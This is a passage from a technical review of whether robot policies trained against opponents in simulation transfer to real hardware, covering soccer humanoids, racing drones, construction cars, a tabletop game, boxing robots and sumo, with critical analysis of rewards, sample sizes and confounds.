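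On hardware, each Go1 located the ball and itself with an onboard laser scanner. In one match, two attackers passed and scored against the scripted ball-chaser. In another, a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. In a one-against-one match, an attacker bounced the ball off the wall into the goal. Su and colleagues present these as individual cases without win rates, so the cases show that tactics from self-play can work on real robots but not how often they do.

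*Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of labour in a penalty game between a humanoid G1, which shoots, and a four-legged Unitree Go2, which keeps goal. The G1 learned its kick from motion capture and then reinforcement learning, while the Go2 learned its saves by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers froze both sets of movements before self-play, in which two high-level policies learned where to aim and where to move against opponents from a shared pool. The goalkeeper earned 5 points for a save and lost 5 for a goal, the shooter's rewards were the opposite, and neither earned anything for feinting.

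Geng and colleagues tested how late the shooter can switch its shot to the other side of the goal. They saved simulated kicks at different moments, commanded a switch, and recorded where the ball went. The switch worked 95% of the time when the ball was 0.8 metres away, but only 2% of the time at 0.5 metres. The success rate fell to 50% about 0.29 seconds before contact. The final side could already be predicted with 92% accuracy half a second before contact, so for about a fifth of a second the shot is predictable but the shooter can still change it.

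The goalkeeper needed both an accurate prediction and enough time to act on it. In simulation, a basic goalkeeper predicted the correct side 37% of the time and saved 24% of shots. Waiting longer raised its accuracy to 73% but left less time to move, and it still saved only 25%. With a better prediction network, the goalkeeper was almost as accurate without the wait and saved 47%.

In one trial with real robots, the G1 changed direction just before it kicked and the Go2 went the wrong way. In another, the Go2 anticipated the shot and blocked it. As with the Go1 matches, the researchers give no success rates for hardware. Those rates would be useful because the tactic depends on tenths of a second. If the real G1 swings its leg a little differently from the simulated one, or the real Go2 starts a little later, the time available for a late change may shrink or shift.

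### Later robots that trained alone

Many soccer robots train without an opponent. According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), engineers train the leading humanoid kicking systems by adapting a recording of a human kick to the robot's body, then rewarding the robot for following it and for where the ball goes. The best shooting result the paper cites for a full-size humanoid is an average miss of 0.73 metres from 3 metres away, with ball speeds of up to 13.1 metres per second. The OP3, a far smaller robot, kicked the ball at up to 3.4 metres per second.

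In some of these projects, the simulator imitates the effects of an opponent instead of including one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, trained a Booster T1, a 1.2-metre, 30 kg humanoid. Random forces on its body imitated contact with other players. The ball also occasionally changed speed or jumped to a new position, as if an opponent or a referee had moved it. The policy observed only the ball and the goal, so it could not have learned to respond to another robot.

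The T1 also used its own camera. Separate software found the ball in the images and sent its position, but not the images, to the policy. In training, the researchers simulated that software's errors, including noise and missed detections. The policy learned to combine one second of position estimates, which reduced the error in the ball's position from 34 to 19 cm in the last second before a kick.

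The T1 scored nearly as often on hardware as in simulation. It scored in 80 to 90% of attempts from the front of the field and 60 to 70% from the back, and it never fell in these trials. The rates are rough because there were only ten attempts per position, but there was no drop comparable to the vision-based OP3's, from 86 to 40%. The T1's policy may have transferred better because it receives positions from a detector instead of pixels, which shields it from differences in lighting and texture. However, the T1 is also a better and sturdier machine than the OP3, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

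When the ball was rolling, the real T1 succeeded more often than the simulated one. Wang and colleagues explain that friction slowed the real ball during the chase, while the simulated ball kept a constant speed. This made the real test easier, so such comparisons need to be read with caution.

A team from Tsinghua University used this policy as one module of its system and won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025, the main international robot soccer tournament, and the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. The team scored 76 goals and conceded 11. The matches show that a policy trained alone can work against real opponents, at least as part of a larger system, but not that it can outmaneuver them. Wang and colleagues list the policy's lack of any response to opponents as a limitation.

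That limitation may matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning*, Maiorana, Spagnoli and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated T1 that dribbled using a depth camera. It succeeded every time on an open pitch and 96% of the time with one stationary obstacle. The rate fell to 46% against an opponent that went for the ball, which suggests that a stationary obstacle is a poor substitute for a player.

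The ball is another source of error that training against opponents would not fix. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) describes a G1 that learned soccer skills from human movements, again without opponents, and then ran zero-shot on hardware. The researchers found that the real ball slowed down at a rate within the randomized range used in training, but it left the foot faster than in simulation. The simulated ball was rigid, and the randomization did not account for how a real, inflated ball squashes on impact, which changes how long the foot pushes it and how it rebounds.

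The most successful team of 2026 also did without self-play. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the University of Bremen's team won every soccer event it entered in the middle size division. Its Booster K1 humanoids learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning. The team wrote the tactics by hand, in a structure that resembles systems from more than 20 years ago. These tactics include blocking, in which a defender marks an opponent by standing between it and the goal, giving priority to opponents in dangerous positions.

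At RoboCup 2026 the team won its eight matches by a combined 73 goals to 3. Hasselbring and colleagues credit the team play they had developed on earlier robots and the new walk, which reaches 2 metres per second and let their robots compete for the ball everywhere on the field. They also had the fewest penalties per game of any team. The results show that robots can dominate real matches with movements learned through reinforcement learning and blocking programmed by engineers. However, tournament results can't be used to separate the effect of the tactics from that of the walking, or to determine whether self-play would have made the team stronger.

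## Does training against an opponent improve transfer to hardware?

The soccer robots that trained against opponents and those that trained alone had different bodies, tasks and simulators, so comparing them cannot show whether training against opponents improves transfer to hardware. Pasumarti and colleagues came much closer to a controlled test with racing drones. They trained policies with and without a rival, using the same simulator and domain randomization, and flew them on identical drones. They conclude that competition with a sparse reward improves transfer.

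### Four ways to train a racing drone

Each policy sets a quadcopter's total thrust and how fast it rotates around its three axes. It observes the drone's own velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the rival's position and velocity. Pasumarti and colleagues varied the reward and whether a second drone was learning in the same race:

| | One drone in training | Two drones in training |
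|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Dense solo: progress towards the next gate | Dense competitive: progress, plus gaining ground on the rival |
| Sparse reward | Sparse solo: passing gates and completing laps | Sparse competitive: the same, with more for leading |

The progress reward at each step is

r_prog = d_{t−1} − d_t

where d_t is the distance to the centre of the next gate. Most earlier work on drone racing used a reward of this kind. The dense competitive policy also earns points for improving its position relative to the rival, as long as the rival is no more than 10 metres ahead or 5 metres behind.

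The sparse competitive reward is

r_t = r_pass + r_lap − r_cmd − r_crash

- r_pass is 10 for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing it in second place.
- r_lap is 50 for completing a lap in the lead.
- r_cmd is a penalty for commanding fast rotation.
- r_crash is 2 for a crash that ends the drone's race and 0.1 for each step of lighter contact.

A lap of either track includes six gate passages, so a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points per lap and one that trails throughout earns 30. The crash penalty is small by comparison, but a crashed drone also loses any points it could have earned later.

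This reward is less sparse than one given only for winning. At racing speed a drone passes a gate about every 0.8 seconds, and early in training it can earn some reward by getting through just the first gate, even clumsily.

A drone flying alone presumably always counts as leading, so it earns 10 points per gate at any speed. Discounting gives it only a mild incentive to fly faster. Racing a rival gives it a stronger one, because arriving second halves the gate reward and forfeits the lap bonus.

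Two separate networks learn at the same time, each racing the current version of the other, whereas most of the self-play described so far draws opponents from a pool. Pasumarti and colleagues kept whichever network had earned more reward. This gives the competitive methods a slight advantage, because each competitive run produced two candidates and each solo run produced only one.

### Win rates in simulation

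The two tracks were a figure of eight (the lemniscate track) and a more complex one with a steep dive between two gates. Each had a version with obstacles, placed so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The drones did not observe the obstacles, so they had to learn where the obstacles were on the track. Pasumarti and colleagues tested each solo policy in 50 runs of three laps on each version.

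| Track | Dense solo: runs completed | Average lap | Sparse solo: runs completed | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The dense solo policy was faster on the open tracks but never completed a lap with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this failure to the progress reward, which penalizes flying away from a gate. Over a whole approach, the progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the drone takes. A detour that begins by moving 1 metre away therefore loses 1 point and later regains it. But a drone that has not yet found the way around receives only the penalty, so the reward gives it little incentive to explore further.

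The sparse solo policy managed the lemniscate obstacles in 98% of runs without any rival. On that track, changing the reward was enough.

Pasumarti and colleagues then raced the four policies against one another, with 50 three-lap races per pairing on each version of each track. The sparse competitive policy won 91.17% of its races on average. In five of its twelve pairings, the opponent could not complete the course: both dense policies on both obstacle tracks, and the sparse solo policy on the complex obstacle track. Even if the sparse competitive policy won all 250 of those races, it must also have won about 85% of the 350 races against opponents that could finish.

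The sparse competitive policy had its weakest results on the open lemniscate track, where it won 62% of races against the sparse solo policy and 66% against the dense competitive one. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results to opponents that often flew into it or behaved erratically. Against the dense solo policy, it won all 50 races on the lemniscate track and 42 of 50 on the open complex track.

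The fairest test of competition compares the two sparse policies, which differ only in whether a rival was present during training. The one trained with a rival could fly the complex track with obstacles, while the one trained alone never completed three laps there in 50 runs. This is good evidence that a rival can help a drone learn a difficult course in simulation, but a policy that learns more in simulation may still lose just as much performance on a real drone.

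### Results on real drones

For the hardware tests, Pasumarti and colleagues rebuilt both tracks in an indoor arena, where 25 motion-capture cameras tracked the drones. A network received the positions 100 times a second and sent commands to each drone by radio.

The main measure of transfer was the difference between a policy's average speed in simulation and on the real lemniscate track. This gap was about 43% smaller for the sparse competitive policy (0.43 metres per second) than for the dense solo policy (0.76). The paper gives 44.7%, slightly more than the rounded speeds allow. The sparse competitive policy also had far fewer collisions per attempted lap, and fewer of them ended its race.

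These figures come from three races of three laps per comparison, so each policy flew at most nine laps per track, and fewer if it crashed. Such a small sample can reveal a large difference in crash rates but cannot measure it precisely. The paper reports training curves from three runs per method but does not report hardware results separately for each run, so the gap between the two policies might partly reflect luck in training.

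The other drone also complicates the measurement. The paper describes the transfer tests as head-to-head races, but the dense solo policy had trained alone. Some of its crashes may have happened because it had not learned to avoid another drone, rather than because of errors in the simulator. A rival can also affect speed. In simulation, the sparse competitive policy flew 0.6 metres per second slower on average after its rival had crashed, nearly twice the 0.33 difference between the two speed gaps. Testing each policy alone would remove both problems.

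In the races, the sparse competitive policy did better than the dense solo policy on the lemniscate track, and on the complex track it won two races and drew the third. With three races per pairing, even winning all three would be compatible with a true win rate as low as 29% at the 95% confidence level. Across all opponents on the real lemniscate track, the two policies had the same average win rate, because the sparse competitive drone crashed in all three races against the dense competitive drone, an unfamiliar opponent.

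### The reward and the rival changed together

The speed gap is available for only two of the four policies, at opposite corners of the design:

| | One drone in training | Two drones in training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 0.76 m/s | Not reported |
| Sparse reward | Not reported | 0.43 m/s |

If G is the missing gap for the sparse solo policy, the improvement splits into two parts:

0.76 − 0.43 = (0.76 − G) + (G − 0.43)

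The first bracket is the effect of changing the reward for a drone that trains alone, and the second is the effect of then adding a rival. Only their sum, 0.33, is known. The rival would account for none of this reduction in the gap if G were 0.43, and all of it if G were 0.76.

Some of the improvement might have come from the sparse reward, even without a rival, because it led to gentler flying. In simulation, the sparse solo policy flew the open lemniscate track 12% slower than the dense solo one. A slower drone meets less drag and puts less load on its motors, so errors in the simulated drag and motors should affect it less.

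Results from Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that competition alone is not enough for good transfer. Their dense competitive policy had a rival throughout training, but they report that it transferred badly and lost consistently on real drones. This does not prove that competition harms transfer, because the policy was already weak in simulation, where it often did worse than the dense solo policy. They suspect that two dense reward terms are hard to balance.

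The best evidence in favour of competition comes from the lemniscate track with obstacles. According to Pasumarti and colleagues, only the sparse competitive policy completed it on a real drone. The two dense policies' failures are weak evidence about transfer, because both had also failed on this track in simulation. But the sparse solo policy had completed 98% of its simulated runs. If it failed on the real track, it lost almost all of that performance in transfer, while the policy trained with the same reward against an opponent did not. The paper reports this only as a qualitative observation and doesn't give the number of attempts.

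Filling in the table would take little flight time. If one policy crashed on 30% of laps and another on 10%, flying about 60 solo laps with each would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five seconds a lap, that is about five minutes per policy, although the researchers would need to repeat the test with several independently trained policies of each kind.

### Could a rival act as randomization?

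Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the better transfer may be related to adversarial domain randomization, but they leave the idea for future work. This approach concentrates on simulator settings that make the policy fail, rather than picking settings at random. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that runs several versions of the simulated physics and trains on the one in which the policy gets the lowest reward. They list adversarial training as a way to reduce errors in how a simulator represents motors, sensors and movement.

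A rival drone is only loosely comparable to these methods, because it changes where its opponent has to fly, not the simulated drag or motor strength. A drone that has to swerve around a rival enters gates from odd angles and at unusual speeds, and it practises recovering. This practice could plausibly help on real hardware, where a small modelling error can push a drone off its usual line in much the same way.

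The G1 robot walked more steadily after training against a learned attacker, which makes it more credible that training against an opponent improves transfer to hardware. But that attacker tampered directly with the robot's sensors and motors and was rewarded when the robot fell. A racing drone gets no direct reward for making its rival crash and benefits only because the rival can no longer take the lead.

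One way to test the suggestion is to train a sparse solo policy while the simulator knocks the drone off course at random. If it transfers as well as the sparse competitive policy, the benefit comes from varied situations, and a rival is one way to produce them. Another control would be a "ghost" rival that the drone can observe and must beat to each gate but cannot touch, which would keep the pressure to fly fast but remove the collisions.

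### Competition with a dense reward

A larger racing study shows that competition and a dense reward can work together. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained 220-gram drones to race in groups of four. Each drone was rewarded for progress towards the next gate, with a penalty for flying too close to another drone and a small bonus for race position. At the drones' average speed in simulation, progress adds about 0.3 points per step, while the difference between first and last place is only 0.0075. The other drones therefore affected the reward mainly through the penalty for flying too close.

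Geles and colleagues compared five training methods in simulation, including training alone, training four drones together, and a league. In the league, a drone raced its own past versions three quarters of the time and otherwise a fixed set of policies trained by other methods. They tested each policy against copies of itself, in groups of up to eight, and in mixed races against policies from the other methods. In the races against copies, the solo policies crashed 77.99% of the time and the league policies 23.30%, averaged over group sizes. In the mixed races, the league policies' average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than the solo policies'.

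Most crashes were collisions between drones. The solo policies could not observe other drones, and when four identical copies started together, they all took the same line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time. The large difference in crash rates is evidence that training with others helps a drone share a track. It provides little evidence about errors in the simulator, because both rates come from simulation.

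On hardware, the league policy transferred well at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. It completed all 13 of its solo time trials and covered 90.87% of the distance on average in races between four drones. However, Geles and colleagues compared it on hardware only with a human champion, not with a solo-trained policy, so we cannot tell from these results how much training against rivals contributed to transfer.

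Geles and colleagues also simulated downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push downwards, which can disturb another drone passing below. They trained policies with and without this rough simulation, then had two drones fly in circles, with one half a metre above the other. When the lower drone had trained with downwash, it held its altitude steadily and sped up to get out of the disturbed air. Without that training, its altitude varied much more as it followed the upper drone. Training against a simulated rival can prepare a policy for downwash only if the simulator models it.

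In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train policies for a chase between two drones, in which the pursuer tries to keep the evader in its field of view. When each side trained only against the newest version of the other, the evader stopped finding ways to escape, and the pursuer ended up keeping it in view more than 90% of the time. Drawing opponents from a pool prevented this. In real flights, the evader dashed to one side and cut back behind the pursuer, a manoeuvre similar to one it had used in simulation. Tang and colleagues do not give success rates for these flights or compare them with flights by a policy trained without a learning opponent, such as one that chased a target on a fixed path.

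### Robot cars that build

Most of the reported improvement in transfer for a team of robot cars was measured in a second simulator, not on the cars. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, built small cars that can drive under a hollow block, lift it and carry it elsewhere, and can also unfold ramps and drive up them. In a cooperative task, the cars build the letters "TPX". In a competitive one, two teams each try to build a two-storey structure, but one block is missing, so only one team can finish.

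The competing teams take turns learning. Once one team's success rate reaches a threshold, the program freezes that team's policy and trains only the other team until it learns to counter the frozen policy.

The training simulator, built on the PyBullet physics engine, moves all the cars at once in equal steps. Real cars don't stay synchronized, because a car that is already rolling covers the next square faster than one starting from rest, and turning takes even longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a slower, more realistic simulator in Gazebo, another robot simulation program, where cars can finish their actions at different times. They call the difference between the two simulators the "sim-to-real gap."

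Their remedy is called out-of-distribution state initialization. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the fast simulator.
2. Run it in the realistic simulator, or on real cars, and record the situations that arise.
3. Add some of those situations to the starting positions in the fast simulator.
4. Train the policy again.

In the experiments, the recordings came from Gazebo. Zhao and colleagues cut three of them into five segments each and used the first moment of each segment as a new starting position, so the policy practised continuing from the awkward arrangements cars get into when out of step. They compared the method with domain randomization, which here meant replacing 30% of the cars' actions with a stop.

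| Training method | Cooperative: PyBullet | Cooperative: Gazebo | Competitive: PyBullet | Competitive: Gazebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 97% | 47% | 73% | 43% |
| With random stops | 90% | 50% | 73% | 47% |
| With new starting positions | 98% | 67% | 76% | 53% |
| With both | 99% | 77% | 72% | 67% |

The headline gain of 20% is the rise from 47 to 67% in the cooperative task, or from 14 to 20 successes in 30 Gazebo trials each. The standard error of that difference is about 12.5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The same change raised success by 10 points in the competitive game. Combining both methods produced more convincing gains of 30 points in the cooperative task and 23 in the competitive one. The new method also had advantages over PPO alone, because it involves a second round of training and uses data from the simulator in which the researchers tested it.

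With PPO alone, the success rate fell by 50 percentage points between simulators in the cooperative task and by 29 in the competitive one. Competition may not explain the difference, because the tasks involve different structures and define success differently. Zhao and colleagues add the two teams' win rates together in the competitive game, so any game that either team finishes counts as a success. This can make a building task seem to transfer better just because two teams have a chance to complete it. A fairer control would have one team build the same two-storey structure with no other team in the arena.

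On the real cars, Zhao and colleagues saw a tactic that had also appeared in both simulators. A car drove into the other team's area and raised a block to stop that team from finishing. They show the real games on video but do not report success rates for them. They say their first policies on real cars had a relatively low success rate, which led them to develop the new method.

### A tabletop game with a learned motor model

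*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with a machine that plays KLASK. In this table game, each player uses a magnet under the board to move a striker and hit a ball into the opponent's goal. The machine costs less than $2,500 and has a motorized carriage for each player. An overhead camera tracks the ball and strikers, and the policy sets the striker's speed in two directions.

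The policies trained through self-play in Isaac Lab, earning 1 point for a goal and losing 1 for conceding or for an own goal. They also received extra rewards for staying close to the ball and moving it towards the opponent's goal, which faded during training. Ramachandran and colleagues compared this reward schedule with others in simulated tournaments. Policies trained with the best schedule reached an Elo rating of about 1283, against 1240 for those trained with the sparse reward alone, which played passively. A 43-point difference corresponds to winning about 56% of games.

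Ramachandran and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing opponents. A pool that favoured recent versions worked about as well as a pool sampled at random, while training against only the best opponent was unstable. All three methods involved an opponent, and they did not repeat the comparison on the physical board, so it cannot show whether competition helps a policy transfer or which kind of self-play transfers best.

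The most informative transfer experiment changed how the simulator modeled the motors. In the first simulator, the motors followed commands almost perfectly, and policies trained there failed immediately on the real machine, even with domain randomization. Ramachandran and colleagues then recorded how the real motors responded to commands and trained a small network to predict the carriage's next speed from the previous ten time steps. Policies trained in a simulator with this network transferred zero-shot, and the best of them had trained without domain randomization.

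The project's standard method implies that the failed policies also trained through self-play. If they did, training against an opponent, even with randomization, did not make up for a poor model of the motors. This is evidence against relying on competition as a general substitute for accurate simulation. A rival striker can create unusual positions, but a policy cannot learn from it how long a real motor takes to reverse if the simulated motor reverses almost at once.

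The transferred policy could defend and score against simple opponents, but it won only one of ten games against a recreational human player. It averaged 7.4 blocks and 5 strikes per game, with only 1.8 hits going towards the goal. It often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. Part of the error came from the magnet, because the striker lags about 0.4 centimetres behind the carriage when it changes direction. The motor model predicted the carriage's speed well, with a typical error of 0.013 metres per second, but that was not enough to give the striker's exact position.

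KlaskTron would suit the missing test of competition better than a pair of drones, because the board resets itself and a crash does not destroy the machine. In simulation, one policy could train through self-play and another could practise alone with balls launched at random, both using the same motor model. The test would count how often each policy hits a moving ball on the real board. Keeping the other striker parked would separate the effect of training against an opponent from the effect of facing one in the test.

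## Boxing and sumo on real robots

Robots win at boxing and sumo by making contact, whereas racing drones try not to touch each other and the soccer robots lost points for walking into an opponent. Boxing and sumo should therefore give the clearest evidence on whether hitting and shoving learned in simulation still work on a physical robot. So far there is some evidence for punches, mostly in pictures, and almost none for shoves.

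### How RoboStriker learns to box

RoboStriker, the boxing system of Yin and colleagues, trains a simulated G1 in three stages, the first without an opponent. The researchers recorded professional boxers punching, defending and moving around, then added a mirror image of every clip, for a total of about 30 minutes of motion. They adapted this motion to the G1's proportions and trained a tracking policy to reproduce it. At each step, the policy receives the state of the robot's body and the next few poses in the recording, and outputs target angles for 29 joints.

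Its reward is a sum of terms of the form

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

where e is the difference between the robot and the recording, and σ sets how much error is acceptable. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Yin and colleagues used σ = 0.3 for the position of the robot's body. If the unit is metres, an error of 10 cm earns 89% of the maximum and an error of 30 cm earns 37%.

The tracking policy cannot be used in a fight because it needs a recording to follow. In the second stage, an encoder network therefore compresses the tracking policy's inputs into a code of 32 numbers, z, and a decoder network turns z and the robot's proprioception into joint targets. The two networks are trained together to reproduce the tracking policy's commands. Another network, the prior, learns which codes usually go with a given posture. During a fight, a boxing policy chooses codes from the set of possible codes,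 called the latent space, and the decoder moves the joints.

The program scales every code to length 1 before passing it to the decoder, so the boxing policy can't send an extremely large code that might produce a movement unlike anything in the recordings. This makes falls less likely, but a normal punch at the wrong moment can still unbalance a robot.

The size of the code also matters. With a code of 8 numbers, points on the robot's body were on average 128 mm from their recorded positions, compared with 38.5 mm for 32 numbers and 35 mm for 64. Yet the robot with 64 numbers won only 39.2% of its bouts against the one with 32. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger space being harder to search during self-play.

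The third stage begins with a warm-up against an opponent that only stands there. The boxing policy outputs an adjustment, Δz, to the code that the prior suggests:

z = normalize(z_prior + Δz)

With an adjustment of zero, the robot makes a typical boxing movement for its current posture. To choose the adjustment, the policy observes the position of each of its fists relative to the opponent's torso, and of each of the opponent's fists relative to its own torso. These four positions make up 12 numbers, none of which directly describes the opponent's legs. The robot earns reward for facing the opponent, approaching it, moving its fists towards it and landing punches. It also earns reward for moving like the recorded boxers, as judged by a discriminator.

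### Fictitious self-play

After the warm-up, two robots learn by fighting each other. Each has a best-response policy, which learns through PPO to beat the current opponent, and an average policy, which learns to imitate the best-response policy's past choices. The average policy learns from a store that holds up to one million of these choices. Once the store is full, new choices replace random old ones less and less often, so that every past choice is equally likely to still be there.

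The average policy serves much the same purpose as an opponent pool, because it keeps a robot from training only against its rival's latest behaviour. During training, each robot switches at random between its average policy and its best-response policy. In the paper's formula, the robot uses the average policy 10% of the time, but in the pseudocode it uses the best-response policy 10% of the time, so it is unclear whether the robots mostly faced their rivals' new behaviour or a summary of their old behaviour.

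After training, the robot fights using the average policy, which learns by minimizing the squared difference between its code and the stored ones. A drawback is that if the robot dodged left half the time and right half the time in the same situation, the policy learns a code between the two, which may not produce either dodge.

Because the decoder no longer changes, competition cannot alter how it turns a code into a movement. The punches come from human boxers, and competition teaches the robot when to throw them, from what distance and in what order. Movement and tactics are less strictly separated than in the boxing system of Rho and colleagues, whose high-level policy picks one of six skills three times a second. RoboStriker's boxing policy can send a new code 50 times a second, so it can blend recorded movements or cut them short.

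### Does the reward allow shoving?

A boxing robot that earns points for any contact may learn to lean on its opponent. Yin and colleagues designed the hit reward in their January version to prevent this. A punch counts only if the fist and the opponent's torso both register contact and the fist is moving towards the target relative to the robot's own torso. A robot that walks into its opponent with its arms out earns no hit reward, because its fists are not moving relative to its torso.

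During self-play, however, the same version also applies the torso-force reward described earlier, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 50 for a valid hit. If the force is in newtons, pushing the opponent's chest with 100 newtons would earn 30 points per step, or 1,500 per second. Leaning chest to chest would earn nothing, because the reward subtracts the equal force on the robot's own torso. The reward might therefore favour long shoves with the hands, but neither version of the paper reports how often the robots shoved.

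RoboStriker gives only 0.3 points for a knockdown, so its robots learned mainly to exchange blows. The sumo humanoids of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, were earning points only for the result of a match by the end of training.

### Results in simulation

Yin and colleagues compared RoboStriker with robots trained in other ways. The landing rate in the table is the share of attempted punches that hit with more than 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag. The last column shows how often the full system won.

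| Training | Landing rate | RoboStriker's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoboStriker | 0.685 | – |
| Random past opponents | 0.420 | 68.52% |
| Newest opponent only | 0.350 | 76.24% |
| No reward for moving like a boxer | 0.490 | 82.41% |
| Fixed opponent | 0.231 | 84.47% |
| Warm-up only | 0.210 | 95.38% |
| No warm-up | 0.050 | 98.50% |
| Self-play directly on the joints | 0.142 | 100% |
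| The same, with a reward for moving like a boxer | 0.285 | 92.50% |

Self-play alone taught the robots very little about boxing. When the policy controlled the 29 joints directly, only 14.2% of punches landed, and without the warm-up only 5% did. Adding the discriminator's reward to joint control doubled the landing rate but left it far below RoboStriker's. This is good evidence that the fighting depended on the pretrained decoder and not just on the preference for human-like movement.

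The win rates are harder to interpret because a bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground. A robot can win by staying upright while its opponent falls. The robot trained without a warm-up landed far fewer punches than the one trained directly on the joints but won 94.17% of their bouts, so balance probably decided most of them.

A measure of uprightness in the January version supports this explanation. RoboStriker scored 0.942 out of 1, and the joint-level robot scored 0.418. A robot would get these scores if it leaned constantly by about 14 and 56 degrees, respectively.

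The rows most relevant to judging competition are the two in which the robot trained against an opponent that did not learn. RoboStriker beat the warm-up policy, which had practised only on a standing target, 95.38% of the time, but that comparison favours RoboStriker because it had the same warm-up and then further training. The robot trained against a fixed opponent is a better control, assuming it trained for about as long as RoboStriker. It landed 23.1% of its punches and lost 84.47% of its bouts, which suggests that training against a learning opponent improves a robot's use of its punches.

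Sampling error isn't a concern for these win rates, because Yin and colleagues ran 81,920 bouts for each pairing (20 rounds of 4,096). In the January version of their paper, they described the same win rates as averages over 20 bouts, too few to produce a figure like 95.38%.

### Two robots in a motion-capture room

For the hardware test, Yin and colleagues put two G1 robots in a room with motion-capture cameras. Markers on each robot's pelvis gave the distance and direction between them 100 times a second. The program combined these positions with the robots' joint angles to calculate where the fists were relative to the target. A pelvis marker does not show where the opponent's fists are, so the defensive inputs presumably required joint readings from the other robot, whereas a human boxer would have to get that information by watching.

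The policies ran on the robots' own processors. To prepare them for hardware, the researchers matched the simulator to measured properties of the robot and varied the contact materials, joint errors and torso's centre of mass. They also pushed the simulated robots from time to time. They set the strength of each joint's controller in proportion to the inertia that the joint has to move:

k_p = I ω²  and  k_d = 2 I ζ ω

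Here k_p pulls the joint towards its target, k_d resists fast movement, I is the inertia, ω is 10 and ζ is 2. With any ζ above 1, an undisturbed joint settles at its target without swinging past it. Each robot also began in a stiff standing mode, because switching straight to boxing could have caused a sudden jump in motor torque.

Yin and colleagues report that the robots moved stably during repeated contact, and they include photographs of the fight. They give no win rate, landing rate, number of bouts or count of falls. The photographs are evidence that a policy trained through self-play can box on a real humanoid without immediately falling over, but they don't show whether its advantage over other policies carried over to the real robots. The decoder's training on human movements and the random pushes might be enough to explain the robots' stability without competition.

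A short tournament would provide much better evidence. The full policy and the warm-up policy could fight ten bouts on two real G1s, swapping robots halfway through. If the two were equally good on hardware, the full policy would win nine or more bouts only about 1% of the time. If its simulated win rate of 95.38% carried over, it would win that many about 92% of the time. Scoring would be easy because a bout ends with a fall. Rho and colleagues' boxing game would be harder to score on hardware, because strikes to the torso or head reduce a robot's hit points and the robot with more points left at the end wins.

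### Fighting moves at the press of a button

A real robot can also perform fighting moves without having trained against an opponent. In *RPG*, Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026) taught a G1 to punch, kick, jump and swing a sword by having it imitate human movements from videos and public datasets. A person holds down a joystick button to trigger each move, and the robot returns to its walking controller when the person lets go.

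Switching between moves was the hard part. A policy trained only to kick has learned to start from the first pose of the kick, but a robot that has just landed from a jump may be leaning or have a foot in the air. Xin and colleagues trained one policy per move and interrupted them at random, so that another policy had to take over from whatever posture the robot was in. The program also sometimes skipped ahead in the recorded movement.

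A further network then learned to blend the four policies:

a = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + w_3 a_3 + w_4 a_4

where a_1 to a_4 are the policies' joint commands and the weights w add up to 1. The arms and legs have separate sets of weights, so the robot can begin a punch while its legs are still finishing a kick.

Xin and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of a first and second move, with 20 attempts at each, apparently in simulation. Policies trained separately by an earlier method completed an average of 39% of the transitions without falling, and the new system completed 81%. For the hardest combination, a jump followed by a kick, the success rate rose from 5% to 75%.

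Xin and colleagues demonstrated individual moves and transitions on the real G1, including three jumps in a row. The robot's inputs describe its own body and the movement it should imitate, but not an opponent. The person with the joystick supplies all the tactics, and the researchers leave autonomous target tracking to future work. Their system shows that a real G1 can punch and kick without any competitive training.

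If a person triggers the moves in a public robot fight, the fight can test whether a robot keeps its balance under real blows, but the operator chooses when to attack. The word "autonomous" can be misleading, because a robot may balance and punch by itself while a person decides when it should punch. Video alone rarely shows who is making that decision. Treating a public fight as evidence of learned tactics requires knowing whether anyone was sending commands and how the robots located each other.

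### Looking for sumo on hardware

No published experiment appears to have taken a sumo policy trained through self-play in simulation and run it on a physical robot. Zhong and colleagues trained simulated ants in RoboSumo and believed that success there could carry over to the real world, but they tested only in simulation. The ants that reused their sumo movements to push a cube were also tested only in simulation. Zhao and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that real-world examples of reinforcement learning for competition between teams of robots were still hard to find.

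Real robots have also learned sumo without a simulator. In *GP-Sumo* (2006), Sharabi and Sipper used two sturdy wheeled robots in a ring 140 cm across. The robots had no onboard sensors, so overhead cameras tracked them and two computers sent commands to their wheels. The control programs came from genetic programming, which repeatedly tests a population of programs, keeps the better ones, and combines or alters them to make the next generation.

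Each population had only 20 programs, and a run took about 35 hours. Even without pauses between fights, that allows only about 3,150 fights of 40 seconds each, far less experience than a simulated robot gets.

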